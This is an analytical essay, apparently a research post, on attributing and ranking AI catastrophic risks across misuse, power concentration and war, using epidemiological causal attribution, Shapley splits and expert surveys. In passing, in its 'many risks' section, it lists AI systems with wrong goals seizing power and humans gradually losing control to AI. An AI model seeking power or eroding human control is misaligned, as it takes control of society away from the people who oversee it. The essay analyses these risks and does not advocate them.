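Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside count concentration of power as malicious use. They call it "top-down" misuse because governments and companies commit it, while "bottom-up" misuse is committed by citizens. Suppose our analyst reads their paper, agrees, and relabels the direct power grab as both misuse and concentration.

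| Way of counting | Misuse | Concentration | War | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every path, before | 6% | 9% | 4% | 19% |
| Every path, after | 8% | 9% | 4% | 21% |
| First cause, before | 6% | 5% | 1% | 12% |
| First cause, after | 8% | 3% | 1% | 12% |

Sorted by first cause, misuse used to be slightly ahead of concentration and is now far ahead. But nobody has become more likely to seize power or release a virus, and the total is still 12%. (Sorting by final harm gives the same figures as before, because the power grab still ends in dictatorship.)

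If two experts publish different figures for misuse, they may therefore agree completely about what is likely to happen.

Agreeing on definitions can stop us from counting the direct power grab twice, because it is a single act with two names. Definitions can't settle how to count the attack that leads to dictatorship, because the attack and the seizure of power are different events, committed by different people, and both are part of the same catastrophe.

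### Why removal shares can exceed 100%

A category's removal share is the share of the total risk that would disappear if we eliminated that category. Eliminating misuse would prevent 6 of the 12 percentage points of risk, or 50%. The removal share is 75% for concentration and 33% for war, so the three add up to 158%.

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, routinely get results like this without having made an error. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain such results by distinguishing two senses of "cause". A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that makes a disease inevitable. Each condition in the set is a component cause. Turning on a light, for example, takes a flipped switch, electricity, good wiring and a working bulb. We tend to mention only the switch because it is usually the last thing to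 change.

Removing any one component stops that set of causes from producing the disease. If a case of cancer needs both smoking and asbestos, removing either one would prevent it, so we attribute the whole case to each.

*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which 35 of 1,000 people who smoke and work with asbestos get lung cancer.

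| Why they got lung cancer | Cases | Prevented by removing smoking | Prevented by removing asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither smoking nor asbestos | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoking without any help from asbestos | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Asbestos without any help from smoking | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Smoking and asbestos together | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 25 |

Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases (86%), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%). (The manuscript gives 61% for asbestos, but 25 out of 35 is 71%.) The percentages add up to 157% because 21 cases are counted in both. Removing both would prevent 30 + 25 − 21 = 34 cases.

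In our model, the attack that leads to dictatorship resembles the 21 cases that needed both exposures, because the dictatorship requires a terrorist to carry out the attack and a government to exploit it. The two causes don't have to act at the same time. Pearce and Greenland mention someone who smokes from age 18 to 20 and works with asbestos from 45 to 65. Similarly, a government could pass an emergency law after an attack, and a president could use that law to seize power twenty years later.

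Believing that the shares must add up to 100% leads to bad arguments. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this a fallacy, because a cancer that smoking helped to cause may also have required an exposure at work. In the same way, eliminating war would remove a third of the risk, even though the shares for misuse (50%) and concentration (75%) already add up to more than 100%.

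A similar mistake is to treat the shares as a measure of how much we understand. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, some people have taken a share of about 25% for the main known risk factors for breast cancer to imply that the other 75% is unexplained. But an unknown cause may also have contributed to many of the cases in the 25%.

A category can have a very high share just because it is broad. Rothman and Greenland point out that 100% of any disease is environmental if "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, since some such condition is part of every sufficient cause. They argue that 100% is genetic too. Martin's definition of misuse is similarly broad, covering every existential catastrophe that comes mainly from human decisions about AI. If we used it in the model, with the threshold for a catastrophe raised to match, misuse would have a removal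 share of 100%, but we would learn nothing about how to prevent any of the five paths.

Removal shares can also add up to less than 100%. Pearce and Greenland describe a person who will fall ill if exposed to either of two causes. Similarly, suppose a president will cancel elections after either a terrorist attack or a border war, and both happen in the same month. Preventing only one of them would not have saved the elections, so each has a removal share of zero, although preventing both would have saved them.

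### The Shapley split

Sometimes we do want shares that add up to the total, for example to draw a pie chart of where the risk comes from. We could simply divide each path equally among the categories it needs. Misuse would get all of the attack alone and half of the attack that leads to dictatorship:

- Misuse: 2 + 4/2 = 4%
- Concentration: 4/2 + 2 + 3/2 = 5.5%
- War: 3/2 + 1 = 2.5%

These add up to 12%. This is an example of the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them.

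The general definition of the Shapley value doesn't mention paths. If we eliminate the three categories one after another, we can credit each with the risk that disappears when we eliminate it. The order matters, because once we have eliminated misuse, the attack that leads to dictatorship is gone and concentration gets no credit for it. The Shapley value is a category's average credit over every possible order. To calculate it, we need to know how much risk would disappear if we eliminated each combination of categories. Epidemiologists define effects of this sort by asking who would still fall ill if we changed several risk factors at once, as *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* does.

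| Order of elimination | Credit to misuse | Credit to concentration | Credit to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, concentration, war | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Misuse, war, concentration | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Concentration, misuse, war | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Concentration, war, misuse | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| War, misuse, concentration | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| War, concentration, misuse | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The top row matches sorting by first cause, and the last row before the average matches sorting by final harm. Because misuse always comes before concentration in this model, and concentration before war, sorting by first cause credits the category we could have stopped earliest, and sorting by final harm credits the one we could have stopped last. The Shapley split doesn't favour earlier or later categories.

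An equal division is fair in that sense, but it is still a convention. Rothman and Greenland give an example that counts against any such division. Certain chickens develop yellow legs only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees only one develop yellow legs, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that breed, feeds some birds yellow corn and the rest white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Rothman and Greenland say there is no reasonable way to allocate part of the causation to genes and part to diet.

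Political scientists could disagree in the same way. One who compares countries that were all attacked will find that democracy failed where the leader was ambitious, while another who compares countries with equally ambitious leaders will find that it failed where there was an attack. Attributing half of the failure to each cause doesn't settle their disagreement.

The split also depends on how we draw up the list. If we label the direct power grab as misuse as well as concentration, misuse rises to 5% and concentration falls to 4.5%, so they change places. We can also make any category look less important by dividing the categories that overlap with it. Suppose we list power grabs and power concentration separately, and the attack that leads to dictatorship involves both. That path then has three links instead of two, and misuse falls from 4% to about 3.3%.

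One way to avoid this is to stop dividing paths among categories. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a method that weights each class of sufficient causes instead of each exposure, and the weights add up to 100%. In our model, the attack that leads to dictatorship would get 33%, the war that starts from fear 25%, the attack alone and the direct power grab 17% each, and the other war 8%. These figures stay the same whatever we call the paths, but they don't give us the ranking of misuse, power concentration and war that we set out to make.

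### Risks and risk factors

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6. He defines an existential risk as one "that threatens the destruction of humanity’s longterm potential". *What is existential security* explains that this destruction could mean extinction, a collapse from which we never recover or an unrecoverable dystopia. An existential risk factor is anything that makes such a catastrophe more likely, whether or not it could cause one directly.

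Ord uses great power war to illustrate the idea. He imagines that we could press a button and rule out any such war for the next hundred years. He guesses that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, or

1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60.

That is more than one percentage point, while Ord puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%. People who care about existential risk may be impressed by someone who works on asteroids, but think that someone who tries to reduce tensions between the United States and China works on something else. Ord thinks they should take work on those tensions seriously too.

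His figure of one tenth is the share of risk that would disappear if one cause were removed, and he notes that such shares don't have to add up to one. If we removed war first, removing another cause would reduce the risk by less than its stated share, because some of the risk it would have removed would already be gone.

Ord expects ruling out war to help because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Both benefits could come even in a century that would have had no great power war anyway. So the threat of war can do damage without a war, much as fear of a rival's power can cause a war even if the rival never gains that power.

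Misuse, power concentration and war can each be either a risk or a risk factor. An engineered virus would be an existential catastrophe if it killed everyone, but a risk factor if it killed two million people and helped a would-be dictator. Similarly, a coup in one country may be a step towards a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and a small war may weaken the institutions that would have prevented something worse.

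The distinction between risks and risk factors applies better to links in a path than to whole categories. If we treat every catastrophe in our model as existential, the last link in each path is the risk and any earlier link is a risk factor.

| Category | As the final harm | As an earlier link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Concentration | 6% | 3% | 9% |
| War | 4% | 0% | 4% |

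In this model, two-thirds of the danger from misuse comes from its role as a risk factor. A list of only direct risks would put misuse last, at 2%. War is never a risk factor, but only because the model has no path in which a war leads to dictatorship.

Published estimates don't always make clear which roles they cover. Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" this century, and he mentions deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI as a threat. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* leaves open whether the estimate includes such misuse.

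Ord himself calls the idea of risk factors dangerous, because almost anything people care about can be described as one. Better education, for example, might well lower existential risk a little. He worries that people will use the idea to justify what they already wanted to do, and neglect specific dangers that hardly anyone else is trying to prevent.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats every catastrophe as equally bad. If each war were instead ten times as bad as any other catastrophe, we could measure expected harm by multiplying the chances of the two war paths by ten.

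| Way of counting | Misuse | Concentration | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every path | 6 | 36 | 40 |
| First cause | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| Final harm | 2 | 6 | 40 |

War now comes first in two rows. But if we sort by first cause, power concentration is far ahead, because fear of it starts most of the terrible wars. More accurate severity estimates wouldn't make the sorting rules agree, and here they make the disagreement about concentration much larger.

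The model also treats its probabilities as known. The least certain is probably the 4% for an attack that leads to dictatorship. If we sort by first cause, misuse is ahead of concentration only if this figure is above 3%. If we count every path, concentration is ahead by three points whatever the figure is, because an attack that leads to dictatorship adds equally to both totals.

We also assumed that there would have been no dictatorship without the attack. If half of these governments would have seized power anyway, eliminating misuse would remove 4 percentage points of risk instead of 6. Sorting by first cause would still give misuse 6%, because the attack came first.

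Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe how an AI race could lead a company to spend less on security, which could let someone with bad intentions steal its model. Causes can also form a loop. In another of their examples, a race makes researchers careless, they build more capable systems sooner than expected, and this intensifies the race. A loop may have no first cause to sort the catastrophe by. If Norland centralises power because Estia is arming, and Estia is arming because Norland is centralising power, a Norlander will name Estia's weapons as the first cause and an Estian will name Norland's government.

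Finally, one category can make another less likely. Pearce and Greenland mention an example from the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen. One drug may kill a patient by making the blood too acidic and another by making it too alkaline, but a careful combination of the two might be harmless. Similarly, 80,000 Hours points out that great power war would be impossible if one country held all the power. Suppose that eliminating concentration kept rival states in existence for longer and so added 2 percentage points of risk from war. Eliminating concentration would then lower the total risk by 7 points instead of 9, and its removal share would be 58% instead of 75%.

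The effect of eliminating a category on total risk also depends on how we eliminate it. If a surveillance system like the one Bostrom describes prevented every attack but raised the chance of a direct power grab from 2% to 9%, the total risk would rise from 12% to 13%.

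## What surveys and published lists do about overlap

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks. On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the centralisation of power 18.0%, and competition between AI developers or states 16.6%. These figures add up to 55.6%, but the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the three could be much lower, depending on how much they overlap, which the survey didn't measure.

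### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks, 80 rated power centralisation and 68 rated competitive dynamics.

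For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, gives examples of catastrophic harm: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are ("business as usual"), and then assuming that they take cost-effective precautions.

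| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the study gives little reason to rank power centralisation below weapons. Competitive dynamics ties for the highest mean severity but has the lowest chance of catastrophe in the table, so its rank depends on whether we sort by severity or by chance of catastrophe.

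The study includes harm from AI systems that pursue their own goals under "dangerous capabilities", and defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems". Both risks would be smaller if all AI were obedient, but the figures don't show by how much. Most of the danger from weapons and from power centralisation would presumably remain.

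### Where is war?

War is not one of the 24 risks. MIT defines the weapons category as using AI to develop or enhance weapons, including autonomous and nuclear ones, or otherwise to cause mass harm. This covers much of what armies would do with AI. But Saeri and colleagues point out that the category ranges from national programmes for autonomous weapons to lone actors with off-the-shelf tools. A single figure therefore covers both a war between great powers and a terrorist attack.

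Competitive dynamics includes races between "state-like actors", but its definition mentions only unsafe systems, not fighting. But one expert wrote that competitive pressures might worsen tensions between countries, so some of the 16.6% may also be about war.

The experts mentioned the war in Ukraine in their written comments on several risks. An expert commenting on dangerous capabilities estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties there. An expert commenting on disinformation wrote that AI-aided campaigns in Ukraine and Russia had already caused deaths. An expert commenting on the loss of a shared sense of reality gave the war, at a cost of about a trillion dollars, as an example of what disagreement can lead to.

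All three comments could be right, because a war can involve drones, propaganda and disagreement about facts at once. But a similar war in the future would then raise the estimates for three risks, and readers would still have no estimate of how dangerous war itself is.

### A broader kind of power concentration

The study's category of power centralisation is much broader than 80,000 Hours' category of power concentration. It covers any concentration of power and resources among owners of powerful AI, if this makes society more unequal. One expert supported a high rating by noting that the ten largest companies, most of them now AI companies, make up 38% of the S&P 500 index of large American firms. Another feared that big AI companies would squeeze out start-ups. Either development could do a lot of economic damage while leaving governments, courts and voters in charge.

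The threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than in many discussions of AI risk. One expert, commenting on unemployment, gave the example of a million software engineers who normally earn $100,000 a year and lose their jobs for a year. They would lose $100 billion, which the expert took to be catastrophic under the study's rules even if everyone else was flourishing. Saeri and colleagues admit that their examples of catastrophic harm may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

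Their scale separates a power grab from something more lasting. It counts an "authoritarian takeover" as severe and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic, the next level up. However, the experts could use these examples when rating any of the risks. If a terrorist attack led to a permanent dictatorship, experts rating weapons and experts rating power centralisation could both count it, so it could be part of both the 21.0% and the 18.0%.

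### Experts chose their own sorting rules

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge some of this overlap, writing that weapons and dangerous capabilities "overlap in practice", since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. But elsewhere they describe the list of 24 risks as designed to be mutually exclusive.

The list comes from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a collection of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Its compilers put each risk into the single most relevant category. This works well for filing descriptions of risks, but it gives an expert no rule for where to count the deaths in a chain of events like Norland's.

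The comments suggest that experts answered this question in different ways. One raised the scores for competitive dynamics because severe harms "can be traced back to" them, in effect sorting catastrophes by an early cause. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that it directly causes other harms. But an expert on transparency wrote that the harms that follow from opaque AI belong under other headings, and gave opacity only a small chance of harm for its part in them.

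In the five-path model, misuse ranked first when sorted by first cause and last when sorted by final harm. If the experts used different sorting rules, the study's averages mix those rules, and no single correction will remove the double counting.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from the separate figures that at least one catastrophe is very likely. They did not assess that probability, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. We can still use the three figures to calculate the range it must fall in.

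At one extreme, the categories are nested, so that a catastrophe from power centralisation or competition happens only if there is also one from weapons. The chance of at least one is then just the largest figure. At the other extreme, no two of them ever happen together, and we can add the figures. If they are independent, the chance under business as usual is

1 − (0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834) ≈ 46%.

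| Assumption | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | 21.0% | 12% |
| Independent | 46% | 27% |
| Never together | 55.6% | 30% |

If catastrophes tend to occur together, as Saeri and colleagues expect, the chance of at least one under business as usual is probably below 46%. It could be anywhere from just under 46% to less than half that, which matters a lot to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

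The catastrophes on the list can't all exclude one another, because under business as usual the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one, which adds up to at least 180%. Taken at face value, this means that the experts expect nearly two separate catastrophes within five years on average, or that they counted some catastrophes under more than one heading, or both.

The figures are also averages over a panel, which can differ from what any member believes. Suppose Ana gives weapons a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and power centralisation 0%, while Ben gives the opposite answers. The average is 20% for each risk, so someone who assumed that one risk was nested inside the other would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 20%, although Ana and Ben both put it at 40%.

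Now suppose that Ana gives both risks 40% and Ben gives both 0%. Each risk still averages 20%, and if we treat the risks as independent, the chance of at least one is 36%. If we do the same calculation for each person first, we get 64% for Ana and 0% for Ben, which averages 32%.

If the same people had rated all three risks in the Delphi study and answered consistently, their average for "at least one" would have to be between 21.0% and 55.6%. The groups that rated each risk were partly different, so even this wide range is only a rough guide.

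### A survey that tried to separate misuse from war

An online survey in August 2020 did more to prevent double counting. The organisers wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The organisers asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had occurred. Three scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals. The others were war, misuse and "other scenarios".

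The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. These answers are conditional on a catastrophe having already happened, so we can't compare them directly with the Delphi figures. Although the medians were similar, people disagreed strongly, and for every scenario at least one person answered 70% or more.

To keep misuse and war separate, the survey's definition of misuse excluded any misuse in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI. For example, if Estia attacks Norland only because it fears Norland's AI, and an AI-designed virus released in the fighting kills everyone, the catastrophe counts as war, not misuse.

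The rule still allows the same catastrophe to fit both scenarios. Suppose Norland and Estia go to war over an island, and the AI-designed virus again kills everyone. This fits the survey's definition of war, because AI made the war worse and there would have been no existential catastrophe without AI. But the war itself would have happened anyway, so a literal reader would not exclude the virus from misuse.

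Because of the rule, the misuse figure also understates how much we could achieve by preventing misuse. In the first version of the story, everyone might have survived if both armies had agreed to give up AI-designed viruses, even though the war would still have taken place. The survey counts that catastrophe only as war, so its misuse figure doesn't reflect what such an agreement could prevent.

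The survey had no separate scenario for power concentration, but its definition of an existential catastrophe was broad enough to cover a lasting worldwide dictatorship. A respondent who worried about this could have put it under misuse, under war if the dictator came to power by conquest, or under "other scenarios". Some of the 20% for other scenarios may therefore be about power concentration, but we can't tell how much. The organisers later said that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive.

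### 80,000 Hours' list

Power concentration has since become much more prominent. 80,000 Hours first published a profile on it in April 2025. In July 2026, it listed power concentration, engineered pandemics and great power conflict as "core problems", and catastrophic AI misuse among the "emerging priorities". A numbered copy of the list from January, in Small Wars Journal (2026), has power concentration second, engineered pandemics third and great power conflict fifth.

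If a cult uses AI to make a virus, the attack belongs under both engineered pandemics and catastrophic AI misuse. Misuse may be in the lower tier partly because some of its most dangerous cases are already covered by an entry in the upper tier. If so, it would be a mistake to conclude from the list that terrorists with AI are a secondary worry.

80,000 Hours covers repression by governments elsewhere. In explaining its ranking, it names "the use of AI by dictators and other actors to concentrate power" among the highest risks. So a dictator who misuses AI to gain control counts as a case of power concentration, which matches Amodei's distinction between destruction and seizing power.

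80,000 Hours has also merged overlapping entries. In June 2025, it made nuclear weapons part of its entry on great power conflict, because nuclear risks are a major part of the most worrying wars between great powers. It therefore no longer lists the same nuclear war under two headings. The merged entry fits less well for nuclear dangers that don't involve great powers fighting each other, such as a terrorist using a stolen warhead.

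The overlap does less harm here than in a table of probabilities, because the list has no figures to add up. Overlap is also tolerable in a website's topic labels. Under the label "AI-enabled power grabs", 80,000 Hours includes an interview about how AI could transform the nature of war, and nobody is misled if it appears under war as well. A ranking makes a stronger claim than a label, since it implies that one entry deserves people's time more than another.

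### Which cause gets the deaths in a forecasting tournament?

Forecasting tournaments ask people for probabilities and later check how accurate they were. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with tournaments that set a much higher threshold for a catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Estimates from those tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The highest is a sixtieth of the 21.0% that the Delphi experts gave to weapons and cyberattacks.

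The threshold explains some of this difference, but probably not all of it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists in a risk often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

A forecasting tournament with separate questions about each cause also needs a rule for deaths with more than one cause, because someone must later decide which forecasts came true. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that misuse of AI will kill at least 800 million people, and separately the chance that war will. A cult then uses AI to make a virus and releases it, killing 300 million people, and a war that would not have happened without the virus kills another 600 million. Misuse reaches the threshold only if the war deaths count towards it.

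| Rule for assigning deaths | Deaths from misuse | Deaths from war | Questions answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | 300 million | 600 million | Neither |
| First cause | 900 million | 0 | Misuse |
| Every cause without which the person would have lived | 900 million | 600 million | Misuse |

Under the first rule, both questions resolve "no" even though 900 million people die. A forecaster who thought this scenario was likely would need to know the rule before giving any probability. With a threshold of a million deaths, the virus and the war would each meet the threshold on their own, so both questions would resolve "yes" under the first and third rules. A low threshold makes it less likely that a catastrophe will be counted under neither question, but more likely that it will be counted under both.

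### Longer lists can make a danger look larger

People's estimates also depend on how finely a list divides the possibilities. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, one group put the chance that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other people judged the parts of that category separately, and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. Their estimates add up to 73%, although the parts cover the same deaths.

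Tversky and Koehler argue that this happens because a detailed description reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook and makes each one more vivid. The larger total can be more accurate. More than 90% of American deaths are natural, so in this case splitting the category brought people closer to the truth.

If the same thing happens with AI, experts who judge bioweapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons separately will probably give a higher total than experts who judge "misuse" as a whole, even if the three parts don't overlap. If they do overlap, double counting could raise the total further, and we couldn't tell from the total alone how much each effect had contributed.

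In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a related effect in how people divide probability among a given set of possibilities. People seem to start by giving each possibility an equal share, then adjust too little towards what they believe. To see how this could change a ranking, suppose a group's beliefs are 30% for misuse, 40% for power concentration and 30% for war, and its answers are halfway between those beliefs and equal shares.

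| Category | Real belief | Answer if misuse is one entry | Total if misuse is three entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 30% | 32% | 45% |
| Power concentration | 40% | 37% | 30% |
| War | 30% | 32% | 25% |

With three entries on the list, each starts at 33%, and power concentration ends up first. Splitting misuse into three gives five entries that each start at 20%. Misuse as a whole then starts at 60% and ends up well ahead, even though there is no new evidence about terrorists.

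Published lists categorize misuse and war very differently. The Delphi study has three categories under "malicious actors and misuse" and none for war, while the 2020 survey had one scenario for misuse and one for war. Comparing the two could therefore make misuse seem to have grown at the expense of war, when only the headings had changed.

The Delphi experts didn't have to divide points among the 24 risks, so the 2005 finding doesn't apply to their ranking in that way. For each risk, though, they did divide 100 points among five levels of harm. An equal split would put 20% on "catastrophic", which is close to the averages for weapons and for dangerous capabilities. This could be a coincidence, but an expert who believed the chance was 5% and moved only halfway from 20% towards it would answer 12.5%, which is above the study's 10% mark.

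Fox and Clemen found a weaker effect among people who knew more about the subject, although even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. The Delphi experts know a lot about AI, but none of them has seen it cause a permanent dictatorship or a war between great powers, so they have little experience that would move their answers away from an equal share.

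## Are separate rankings coherent?

In the five-path model, misuse came first, second or last depending on how we sorted the paths, although the risks themselves never changed. This suggests an argument against ranking misuse, power concentration and war separately:

1. A ranking of dangers compares how much risk belongs to each one.
2. Some catastrophes involve several dangers, so how much risk belongs to each depends on a sorting rule.
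3. The choice of a sorting rule is arbitrary.
4. So the order of the dangers reflects the rule rather than the world.

People who make such lists can reply that we can rank figures even if they overlap, and that the categories match different remedies and skills. They can add that a list helps people decide where to look first, even if nobody adds up its entries.

### Does the order only reflect the rule?

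Switzerland has more German speakers than French speakers, and this comparison is meaningful even though many Swiss people speak both languages. It would mislead us only if we added the two numbers to get the country's population. Similarly, we can rank the categories in the model by counting each path under every category it involves, which puts concentration first at 9%, followed by misuse at 6% and war at 4%.

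Whether to count every language people speak or only their mother tongues depends on what we want to know. A critic could object that no fact about Switzerland makes either count the right one, but a publisher who wonders how many people could read a French novel should still count everyone who reads French, whatever they spoke as children. Similarly, someone who asks how much risk would vanish without misuse should count every path that needs misuse, while someone who asks what a catastrophe would leave behind should sort by final harm.

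The sorting rule is therefore not arbitrary when the question is clear, so the argument succeeds only against rankings that have no stated question.

Sometimes the rule makes no difference to the order. We can check this by comparing the smallest and largest figures that each category could have. The smallest counts only the paths that involve no other category, and the largest counts every path that involves the category.

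| Category | Smallest figure | Largest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2% | 6% |
| Concentration | 2% | 9% |
| War | 1% | 4% |

These ranges overlap so much that any of the three could rank above any other, depending on the rule. But if the chance of an attack that kills over 100 million people were 12% instead of 2%, misuse would get at least 12% and come first under every rule. A danger with a 0.1% chance and no links to the others would come last under every rule. It makes sense to check whether the choice of rule affects the ranking before arguing about which rule is best.

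People who rank other kinds of risk have the same difficulty. *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) argues that defining the categories requires value choices, which can have important effects on the ranking. Konisky studied comparative risk assessments, which American states and communities have used to set environmental priorities, and found that differences in project design profoundly affected the results. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) reports that the categories in most earlier rankings varied widely, and that nobody had assessed whether the results were valid or reproducible.

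Morgan and colleagues think it could be useful to rank the same risks several times with different categories. They doubt that government agencies have the money or patience for this, but suggest that other groups might do it. Most of the work would be in estimating the chance of each path. If somebody had already done that, producing more rankings would take little work, since we got three from the same five numbers.

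### Do the categories match remedies and skills?

People who are good at designing vaccines are rarely good at negotiating treaties or drafting constitutions. A careers adviser therefore has a reason to list pandemics, war and power concentration separately, even if a single disaster could involve all three.

However, people's skills match particular steps on the path to a catastrophe better than they match whole categories of risk. For example, a lawyer who persuades parliaments to put expiry dates into emergency laws doesn't prevent terrorist attacks, but she makes it less likely that an attack will end in dictatorship. If we sort catastrophes by first cause, all the risk she removes counts as misuse risk. A lawyer who saw misuse at the top of such a ranking might decide that the most important work was for biologists, and overlook work like this.

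A remedy for one danger can also make another worse. Martin concludes that many risks from the misuse of AI require "seemingly contradictory approaches", such as stopping terrorists while also stopping surveillance from spreading beyond its original purpose. One of his routes to totalitarianism begins with surveillance that the world needs as protection against people with dangerous AI. He classifies this route under totalitarianism, although it starts as a remedy for terrorism, because he sorts catastrophes by how they end.

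Martin ranks war as the biggest threat. He rates totalitarianism as less plausible, and decay as more plausible but less severe. To compare particular scenarios, he scores each from 1 to 10 for how likely it is and for how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe. He says the scores come from intuition.

Martin puts war first partly because its routes to destruction are clear, but a clear route isn't necessarily a likely one. Historians have described thousands of wars and no worldwide dictatorship, so it is easier to imagine in detail how a war would happen than how a dictatorship would. Martin also warns that a likely but less catastrophic scenario may be a risk factor for something worse. Decay's low place in his ranking therefore doesn't mean that preventing it would do little good, since decay might lead to a war.

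### The "many risks" argument

It is possible to treat dangers as separate without ranking them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to build AGI isn't in any country's interest. Part of their case is that AI poses "multiple credible independent catastrophic risks", by which they mean risks of at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They list five:

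- AI systems with the wrong goals seize power.
- A person or group that controls obedient AI uses it to dominate the world.
- A country starts a preventive war to keep a rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens societies until they collapse for good.
- Competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they have lost control, although each system does what its users want.

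Supporters of racing often assume that research on alignment can make AI safe for whoever wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that alignment by itself would remove only the danger that AI seizes power. The other four don't require AI to have the wrong goals. (They call world domination "misuse", while 80,000 Hours would call it power concentration if only a few people ruled.)

Two dangers are statistically independent if learning that one will happen doesn't change the probability of the other. The dangers on this list don't seem to be independent. World domination is more likely if AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, and preventive war is more likely if governments believe it does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in a footnote that some of the risks may be negatively correlated. For example, if we learned that AI was unlikely to seize power, we might have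 to raise our estimate of the risk of misuse.

A weaker claim is that solving one problem leaves the others unsolved. This can be true even of strongly correlated dangers. Careless drivers are more likely both to crash and to get parking fines, but better brakes reduce only the crashes.

The argument against racing needs only the weaker claim, and only about alignment. It requires that a large risk of at least one other catastrophe remain after researchers have solved alignment. Suppose the chances of world domination and preventive war are then 10% each. If the two are statistically independent, the chance of at least one is 19%. They probably aren't independent, but the argument doesn't require them to be. A positive correlation can lower the chance towards 10%, but not below it, and a negative correlation would strengthen the argument by raising the chance to at most 20%.

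The word could still mislead someone who wanted to use the list for another purpose. It might suggest that we can multiply the probabilities as we would for coin tosses, or that work on one danger has no effect on the others. In the five-path model, eliminating power concentration and the fear of it would also remove 3 of the 4 percentage points of risk from war.

The "many risks" argument also doesn't settle whether to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with a table of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters. Two countries get 3 each if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing would give each country 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the added risks. A country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0. The case against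 racing therefore depends on their other arguments, that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage and that a country can influence whether its rival races.

### Ranking programmes instead

Work to reduce misuse has to be done through particular programmes, such as DNA screening. A charity can pay for one of these and ask how much it would lower the total risk.

The table applies three invented programmes to the five-path model. The first halves the number of terrorist attacks. The second halves the chance that an attack ends in dictatorship, for example by putting expiry dates into emergency laws. The third restricts access to advanced AI, which halves attacks but doubles the chance of a direct power grab by the few people who keep access.

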